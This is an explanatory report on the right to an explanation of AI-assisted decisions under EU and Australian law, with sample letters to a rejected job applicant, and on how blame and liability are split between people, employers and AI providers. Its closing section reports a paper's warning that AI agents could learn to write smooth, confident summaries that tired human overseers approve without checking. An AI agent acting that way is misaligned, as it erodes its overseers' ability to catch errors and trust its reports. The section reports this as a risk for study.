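| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which decisions? | Automated ones, including some scores that another organisation draws strongly on | Those that a deployer bases on the output of a listed high-risk system |
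| Who must answer? | The controller, which decides why and how to use the personal data | The deployer |
| What must they explain? | How the system used the person's data, and why it produced this result | What part the system played, and the main elements of the decision |
| Must the system use personal data? | Yes | No |

One rejection can call for both explanations. If the score of 42 counts as an automated decision under the SCHUFA judgment, the GDPR requires an explanation of the score, but not of what the manager did with it. BEUC believes Article 86 doesn't apply at all where the GDPR right does. AlgoSoc sees Article 86 as filling whatever gap the GDPR leaves, which is closer to the article's words "to the extent that". BEUC's reading is hard to defend, because an applicant whose score counted enough to trigger the GDPR right would lose the explanation of the manager's part.

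### When the right begins

The EU delayed much of the AI Act in July 2026 through an amending law called the Digital Omnibus. Compliance had been harder than expected because technical standards and national enforcement bodies were not ready, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the official text, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

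Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the provisions setting the new dates don't mention. The Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*) should therefore still apply to it. On this reading, the right to an explanation already exists. The reason for the delay also has little to do with Article 86, since an employer doesn't need a technical standard to tell an applicant what the manager did.

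But the right covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which makes the systems in Annex III high-risk, is in the delayed part. Until Article 6 applies, Article 86 arguably has no systems to cover. If Annex III were enough to identify the systems by itself, the right would apply without the exemptions, which are also in Article 6. It would then cover more tools now than after December 2027, which legislators are unlikely to have intended.

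The amended Article 111(2) also points to a later start. For high-risk systems that were on the market before the delayed part takes effect, "this Regulation" applies to operators, including deployers, only if the system's design changes significantly from that date on. So Article 86 doesn't seem to apply to our employer's tool yet, even if the tool already counts as high-risk. Read literally, Article 111(2) might mean that a private employer that keeps using an unchanged tool never owes an explanation under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A court might decide that Article 111(2) was meant to spare companies from redesigning old products, not to deprive people of explanations, but its wording is not limited to design requirements.

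The law is therefore unsettled, and law firms' summaries don't resolve it. For example, SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* ties the new dates to Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which leaves open what happens to a right like Article 86's, which is outside those sections but depends on them. The later date seems more likely, at least for private employers. Our applicant can't count on Article 86 today, but can already use the GDPR if the decision or the score was automated.

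### Two cases from Sofia

The Sofia District Court in Bulgaria has asked the Court of Justice about Article 86 in two cases. In *Yettel Bulgaria* (C-806/24), a mobile phone company is suing a customer over unpaid bills. Inside Global Tech's *CJEU Receives Questions on the AI Act Relating to Automated Decision Making* (2025) explains that the customer believes Article 86 applies to the company's automatic calculation of fees.

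The Bulgarian court asked 17 questions in *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025). It asked whether customers may learn which algorithm and data produced their invoices, whether a court may demand the source code, and whether a judge may review an automated invoice. It also asked whether a customer can be required to pay part of the legal costs if the company explained its algorithm only after suing.

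The case may reveal little about what an explanation should contain. Phone billing doesn't clearly fit any use listed in Annex III, and software that only applies a price list may not count as AI. The Court of Justice could therefore find that Article 86 doesn't apply, without considering what it requires.

*DZI* (C-245/25) is a dispute between two insurers in which an expert witness used software to prepare a report. The software simulates a road accident from data the expert enters, according to MLex's *Bulgarian questions on ‘high-risk AI’ reach top EU court* (2026). EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* lists the ten questions referred to the Court of Justice and adds that the expert adapted the software to European standards and checked its calculations against his own professional knowledge.

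The eighth question matters most for role explanations. The Bulgarian court asks whether the right to an explanation "is satisfied if the expert has verified the outcome" using professional skills and experience. If so, an employer could tell our applicant only that an experienced manager checked the score.

An expert's check of an AI system's output should not replace an explanation to the affected person. Article 86 gives that person a right to an explanation, and they learn nothing from a check that happens inside an organisation. They also can't easily rely on a check without knowing what the expert looked at. In the experiments described earlier, people with relevant training often accepted wrong output. The explanation should still describe any check, since a job applicant would learn something from "the manager compared the dates with your CV and found that they matched".

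Ordinary court practice supports this answer. Górski notes that Polish courts seldom depart from expert opinions, but they can't justify a judgment just by saying that an expert has decided the matter. He likewise expects a bank that relies on a credit score to justify its decision with more than the score.

The seventh question, at the other extreme, is whether the expert must explain the algorithm in full, including elementary calculations. EU Law Radar predicts that if the answer is yes, commercial software will be practically unusable in court, because vendors won't disclose that much. If the answer is no, explanations would reach "exactly as far as the licence agreement permits". As a middle course, an expert could state the speeds and distances he entered, the result, what he checked it against, and whether his opinion would change without it, without revealing any code.

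The Court of Justice may not reach these questions. Annex III covers AI used by a judicial authority, or on its behalf, to interpret facts and law. According to EU Law Radar, a literal reading excludes an expert's software, although the risk of error is the same whoever runs it. Article 86 also assumes that the deployer takes the decision, but here the expert used the software and the court will decide.

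Timing is also a problem. In *DZI*, the Bulgarian court asks whether it may seek an interpretation of rules that don't apply yet. Smith (2026) wrote in May in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* that neither case could succeed on Article 86, "at least not yet".

Neither case appears to have been decided. EU Law Radar lists *DZI* as pending. *Yettel* is not among the judgments from July to October 2026 in NOVA Consumer Lab's *Review of the case law of the European Court of Justice* (2026), but that review is selective, so the omission is only weak evidence that the case is undecided.

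### A general notice in Australia

Australia will require organisations to disclose some uses of automation before a decision is made. From 10 December 2026, under the Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024, organisations covered by its privacy law must describe certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. The duty applies when a computer program uses personal information to make a decision that could significantly affect someone, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making it. The policy must list the kinds of personal information these programs use, the kinds of decisions they make alone, and the kinds they only contribute to.

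A score that a manager considers before rejecting someone would probably be covered, so an employer can't avoid the duty by having a person make the final decision. Applicants could learn from the notice that the employer scores applications, and then know to ask about their own. But the notice is the same for everyone, so our applicant wouldn't learn from it that they scored 42 or what the manager did next. Few people read privacy policies before applying for a job.

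### How much detail?

BEUC wants explanations to cover the system's purpose, the specific personal data it used, its other inputs, and how it reached the outcome. It says explanations should also help people spot breaches of the AI Act, such as biased data or ineffective human oversight, so that they can complain to a regulator. BEUC also wants deployers to send explanations without being asked.

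BEUC is right that people can't contest what they don't know about. But even a long letter wouldn't let our applicant judge whether the provider had tested its tool properly. A regulator with access to the provider's documents could judge that better. The letter could instead give the facts the applicant is best able to check, such as their employment dates, and say where to complain about the rest.

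Górski wants a legal justification instead of a technical description. He compares explaining a model to describing the neurons that fired while a judge was deciding a case, which nobody expects from a judge. He also warns that general descriptions can mislead, because a model may give income half the weight overall while credit history decides a particular case. His examples are a good argument against filling letters with weights and formulas.

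They are a weaker argument for giving a justification instead of an account of what happened. A reason someone composed afterwards doesn't meet the Court of Justice's "actually applied" standard. The Austrian ruling concerned automated decisions, but the standard also makes sense for a manager's decision.

Trade secrets limit explanations of a model more than explanations of its role. Górski reports that European courts have generally not required companies to reveal enough for people to recalculate their own scores. Companies have had to disclose information such as the categories of data and the main factors, but not source code or exact parameters. Under the Court of Justice of the European Union's ruling, a company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's. The ruling also rejects national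 laws that, as a rule, deny access when a trade secret is at stake.

A provider might reasonably want to hide how many points its tool deducts for a short stay in a job. It has a much weaker case for hiding that our manager saw the score at 10:07 and changed the decision 40 seconds later. The employer set the cutoff, arranged the workflow and recorded the manager's steps, so it can usually describe all three without revealing how the tool works.

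### Three letters to the applicant

The letters below all describe the rejection in the specimen decision record. The manager had decided to interview the applicant, then saw the tool's output, which wrongly listed the length of the applicant's last job as three months.

A letter that explains only the model might read:

> Our screening tool gave your application 42 out of 100. The average score was 61. The tool deducted 11 points for short stays in previous jobs and 8 for not having a professional certificate. We will not be inviting you to an interview.

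The applicant can object to the use of short stays as a criterion, and might ask which jobs the tool counted as short stays. They may also pay for a certificate to gain 8 points. They don't learn that a manager read the application without the score and wanted to interview them, so they can't challenge the manager's change of mind.

A letter that explains only the human decision might read:

> A hiring manager read your application and CV and decided not to invite you to an interview. The manager preferred candidates who had stayed longer in their previous jobs.

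This could be an honest summary of what the manager remembers. The applicant, who spent more than three years in their last job, will probably assume that the other candidates stayed even longer. If the letter had mentioned the three months, the applicant could have corrected the mistake but would have blamed the manager for misreading the CV. Nobody would have known to check the tool, which might keep misreading dates in other applications.

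A letter that includes the tool's role might read:

> A hiring manager read your application and CV and chose to invite you to an interview. The manager then saw the output of our screening tool, which gave you 42 out of 100 and stated that your last job had lasted three months. The manager changed the decision to a rejection, mainly because of the length of that job. The manager recalls that they already had doubts before seeing the output, but our records suggest that the output changed the decision. The tool was wrong, as your CV shows that the job lasted more than three years. You can ask for another manager, who will not see the score, to decide again.

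| What the applicant might contest | Model only | Human only | Role included |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The misread date | Only if they ask what "short stays" refers to | Unlikely, as they don't know of it | Yes |
| The manager's reliance on the tool | No, as they don't know that a manager saw the score | No, as they don't know of the tool | Yes |
| The use of short stays as a criterion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
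| The points deducted for each factor | Yes | No | Only if they ask for a model explanation too |

To write the third letter, the employer has to compare the tool's statement with the CV, so it will often find such a mistake before the applicant does. It would then do better to reopen the application immediately than to wait for a request. Sending the letter also means admitting a mistake and contradicting a member of staff, which few employers will want to do unless the law clearly requires it. Article 86 doesn't require it on the narrow reading of "procedure", because the employer could describe its usual process and give the length of the last job as the main element of the decision.

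If the manager recorded no first judgment, an honest letter has to claim less. It might read, "The manager saw the score before reading your application, and we can't tell whether it changed the decision." The applicant could still correct the date and ask for a new decision.

Sending explanations to everyone, as BEUC wants, needn't take long. In the earlier example with 1,000 applicants, the ranking and the cutoff excluded 950 people in the same way. Each could receive the same short letter with their own rank filled in: "Our tool ranked your application 870th. We read only the top 50, so nobody read yours." Only the 45 people whose applications the manager read and rejected would need individual letters, which would take seven and a half hours at ten minutes each.

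## Who is responsible for a decision made with AI?

Once our applicant learns that the tool misread a date and that the manager relied on it, they may ask who is responsible for the rejection. People use the word "responsible" in three senses. It can mean that the decision was someone's to take, that something they did helped to bring it about, or that they deserve blame or must pay for the harm. In the specimen decision record, where the manager changed "interview" to "reject" after seeing the 42, these come apart:

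| | Whose decision was it? | Did they help to cause it? | Are they to blame, or liable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hiring manager | The manager's | Yes, by not checking the date against the CV | Depends on whether they had the time and training to check |
| Employer | It gave the manager the role | Yes, by choosing the tool and the workflow | Often liable for what its staff do at work, even if it did nothing wrong itself |
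| Provider | Not the provider's | Yes, by supplying software that misread the date | Depends on how well it tested the tool, its contract and the law |

A role explanation helps with each column. It names the person who decided, gives evidence of whether the AI's output changed the outcome, and describes what the person could see and do at the time. That description matters for blame. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual philosophical view that people are morally responsible for a bad outcome only if they contributed to it and understood enough about the situation.

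Signing a decision can give someone the role of decision-maker even if they did almost nothing to cause the outcome. Suppose the employer's software asks the manager to approve a list of the 950 applicants who ranked below 50th, and the manager signs it in ten seconds. The ranking and the cutoff would have produced the same rejections whoever signed. On the entropy measure described earlier, the manager contributed nothing, but they may still deserve blame for signing a list they hadn't read. An investigator who asks only who signed may never find out who chose the cutoff.

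### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human operator of an automated system can take the blame for a failure over which they had limited control. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, except that the operator absorbs blame and this protects the technology at the operator's expense.

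One of her main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge of the water level, and operators relied on a misleading reading instead. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Plant managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe and had told workers to cut corners when testing valves. Yet newspapers blamed "human error". A presidential commission criticised the whole system but still wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been minor.

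Elish accepts that the operators made serious mistakes, but argues that the blame was out of proportion to their control. She gives no method for working out the right proportion, and two famous accidents can't show how often this happens. People also use machines to escape blame, as critics say Spanish police do with VioGén. Investigators should therefore check in each case whether the operator was a crumple zone.

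Experiments give Elish some support. In four experiments reported in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) described to about 1,800 people a two-member bank lending team that had made an error, such as discriminating against loan applicants. Nothing indicated which member was at fault. Participants gave the human 7 to 14 points more responsibility, on a 100-point scale, when the other member was an AI than when it was a person. They did this even when they imagined being that human. The researchers think this is because people see an AI as less autonomous and so treat the human as the one who had a choice.

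People who are held more responsible for a decision are not always punished more. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) found that observers considered people who had followed an AI's advice more responsible than people who had followed a human's, but punished both equally.

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to blame that people first place on an AI. The researchers asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases such as an AI system deleting a business's data. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed it and the AI itself. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then explained that software can't bear legal fault and asked everyone to divide the fault again. In 73% of the verdicts that had blamed the AI, the user or the victim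 received some of the AI's share.

Much of that shift comes from scaling up the remaining shares to total 100%. Suppose a juror assigns 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Removing the AI and scaling up the rest gives about 12%, 47% and 41%, although the juror's view of the other three hasn't changed. In this experiment, the user or the victim gained more blame than this scaling would explain in only 27% of verdicts.

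The people in the role may also sense when they have little real control. Faas and colleagues had 274 participants supervise a simulated delivery drone and choose an action in each emergency, while an AI greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe. Participants left with a single action felt less responsible for a crash than those who could choose from two, four or six. Participants could also reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because it couldn't save the drone. The researchers call this a *pseudo-choice*. A manager's power to override the 42 is much the same if they have no time to read the application.

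### Green's case against relying on oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 such policies and finds two flaws. People mostly can't do the checking that the policies require. Relying on that checking anyway makes faulty tools look acceptable and lets agencies and vendors avoid answering for the harm. In Detroit, for example, police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match, and the police chief blamed sloppy detective work.

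Green would put the burden on institutions. Before using a tool, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm for that decision and give evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the case and approve or reject it. Green writes about governments, but a private employer could apply the same test. Before scoring any applicants, it would have to show that its managers catch wrong scores.

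Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County caught some of their tool's wrong scores, so the claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too strong as a general rule. The proposal still holds, because an agency with similar results could present them as its evidence.

A harder objection is that a tool with weak oversight may still lead to better decisions than officials make unaided. Blocking the tool would leave people subject to unaided decisions, which nobody has tested either. Green's scheme can accommodate this if the agency submits a comparison of decisions made with and without the tool. The agency would then have to admit that the tool's accuracy justifies its use and that the reviewer adds little. That account would be more honest than those in most current policies.

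The evidence would also be expensive to gather, and it would go out of date because reviewers can become less careful once they trust a tool. The Dane County bail experiment needed nearly 1,900 cases to detect a modest effect on one judge. A small agency couldn't repeat such a trial every year, though several could share one.

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) responds to the same failures by asking policymakers to decide what the person is there to do, and then to regulate the person and the tool as one system. What the person needs depends on that purpose. Someone there to correct errors needs time and independent information, while someone there to give reasons needs to know the case. Someone there to take the blame needs none of these, and a policy that never states the person's purpose can easily leave them in that role.

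### What defenders want from a human decision maker

Defenders of human decision makers value discretion because rules and scores can't anticipate everyone's circumstances. If our applicant had left a job early to care for a dying parent, a manager could disregard the short stay, while the tool would still deduct the points. This argument holds only when the manager reads the application and has the power to act on it. Discretion also lets managers act on their prejudices, though different managers are less likely than a single tool to repeat the same prejudice.

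They also want the affected person to have a hearing before someone who could be persuaded. A hearing can matter even if it doesn't make decisions more accurate, because people have an interest in being considered and not merely sorted. But a signature doesn't provide a hearing. Nobody considered the 950 applicants below the cutoff, and a letter signed by a manager would mislead them about that. An employer could instead let software decide and offer a real hearing to anyone who asks, although many people who were wrongly rejected would never ask.

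Their other argument is that somebody must answer for the decision, and nobody can question or punish a piece of software. This is true, but an organisation can answer for it instead of a named person. Nguyen and colleagues set out one argument for this without committing to it. Employers generally can't escape liability by blaming an employee's independent choices, so the law could treat a company's AI system the same way. Their own, narrower suggestion is that an injured person could collect all the compensation due from any one party that deployed or used generative AI without reasonable care. Defenders could answer that organisations spread responsibility so thinly that nobody in them feels it, whereas a named person has a reason to take care. The drone experiment suggests that naming a person works only if that person has a real choice.

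### How jurors judge people who disagree with AI

Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how AI affects blame in a study published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. More than 1,300 members of the public read about two lawsuits against a radiologist, one who missed a brain bleed and one who missed an abnormality in a chest scan. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five versions. One didn't mention AI, and the others varied whether an AI had found the abnormality and whether participants learned its error rates. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives these results for the brain bleed:

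| What participants read | Share who sided with the patient |
| --- | --- |
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and participants learned how often its all-clears are wrong | About a third |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly three-quarters |

The radiologist missed the same bleed in every version, but judging them more harshly when the AI found it isn't necessarily unfair, since a warning gives them more reason to look again. How much more reason depends on how often the warnings are false. Suppose an AI screens 10,000 scans, of which 100 show a bleed. It finds 90 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900 scans, or 495. About 85% of its 585 warnings are then false, so a good radiologist must overrule most of them. A jury sees only a warning that the radiologist was wrong to overrule. Bernstein suspects that people imagine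 AI "gets everything perfect", and says that people who know its error rates have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict it.

Other experiments have asked about treatment. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, had 2,000 US adults judge a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI's advice and whose patient then came to harm. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated this in the United States and Germany with a case about a chemotherapy dose. The 1,202 US participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was, from 1 to 7:

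| Dose the doctor gave | The AI had recommended it | The AI had recommended the other dose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Non-standard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

For either dose, the AI's support raised the doctor's reasonableness rating by 0.42 points, while giving the standard dose raised it by only 0.29. When the AI recommended the standard dose, doctors who rejected its advice therefore looked much less reasonable than those who followed it. When it recommended the non-standard dose, the two were rated about equally. The pattern was broadly similar among the study's 248 German physicians, whose profession supplies the experts that German courts rely on. No group rated doctors significantly less reasonable for following the AI than for rejecting it.

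All of these participants judged short written cases without lawyers, witnesses or other jurors, so the exact percentages and ratings won't carry over to real trials.

### When an honest record counts against its author

A doctor who wants to avoid being sued has a reason to agree with the AI, or at least not to record a disagreement. This is awkward for anyone who wants good decision records, because an entry that shows independent judgment can later be used as evidence that the person ignored a warning.

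In hiring, almost all the risk to a manager comes from overriding the tool. Suppose a manager sees 20 applicants with low scores, ten of whom would do well in the job. If the manager overrides the tool and hires all 20, ten will do poorly, and the log will show that each of them had a low score. If the manager accepts every score, the employer loses ten good workers and never finds out. A manager who understands this will enter "reject" whenever they expect a low score. The employer's record of first judgments would then look independent, even though managers had based them on the scores they expected.

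Records can also protect the person who makes them. In a follow-up study with 282 participants, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, Bernstein's team tested whether the radiologist's way of working affects blame. An AI had flagged a brain bleed, but the radiologist called the scan normal. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% of participants found fault when the radiologist had read the scan only after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after. Making a judgment before seeing the AI's result may therefore protect a careful person from blame if they turn out to be wrong. AJMC (2026) cautions that nobody knows whether a second reading also helps when the AI misses the problem.

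An employer or hospital can reduce the incentive to hide disagreement with an AI tool by assessing a person's overrides as a group, including those that proved right, and by giving any investigator the tool's error rates. It can also promise not to discipline staff for a reasoned override that goes wrong, although it can't control how a jury will judge it. Leaving disagreements out of the record would protect staff better, but it would deprive the patient or applicant of evidence they need.

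Moving liability away from the individual would help too. The law review article *Humans Outside the Loop* proposes shifting liability from the person in the loop to the people who create AI products. Nguyen and colleagues describe two legal changes in this direction. Colorado's 2026 replacement for its AI law divides fault between developers and deployers in discrimination cases about important decisions that a covered system materially influenced. From 9 December 2026, the EU will apply strict liability to newly released AI products, so injured people won't have to prove negligence. If the organisation pays, its staff have less to fear from an honest entry. They may also take less care, so it makes sense to keep holding them responsible for what they control, such as whether they open the file.

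### Agents that wear down their overseers

A person can keep a role for years while losing the ability to perform it, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents cause this ("oversight degrades the overseer"). An overseer who approves an agent's steps without checking them gets less practice at the underlying work, and so becomes less likely to notice the next error.

Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make this worse. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success, and tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, agents may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. They present this as a risk and don't show that it has happened.

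Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, whereas a person must authorise an agent's actions while it works, and that agents are improving too fast for people to adjust. The second objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They reply that using these takes the same attention that oversight depletes. The third is that better-aligned agents will need little oversight. They reply that developers can't rely on human ratings to align agents if the raters are worn down.

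The paper draws on software developers' accounts of their own work and on research into other uses of AI, including an early study of brain activity in people writing essays, but it reports no experiment of its own. Its reply about alignment is also incomplete, because agents could improve faster than their overseers' abilities decline. As an earlier example showed, a better tool can lead to fewer bad decisions even if the manager catches a smaller share of its errors.

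That would justify using the agent, but it wouldn't justify counting the manager as a safeguard. Suppose a manager has approved an agent's shortlists for two years without reading an application, and then fails to notice that the agent misread a date. It was the manager's job to check the shortlist, and their approval helped cause the rejection. But if the employer set the pace and gave them no chance to practise judging applications, most of the blame belongs to the employer. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that employers drop output targets that discourage scrutiny, and that nobody oversee work they benefit from approving. An employer that still wants the manager to sign each shortlist should be able to show when that manager last judged applications without the agent, and how well they did.
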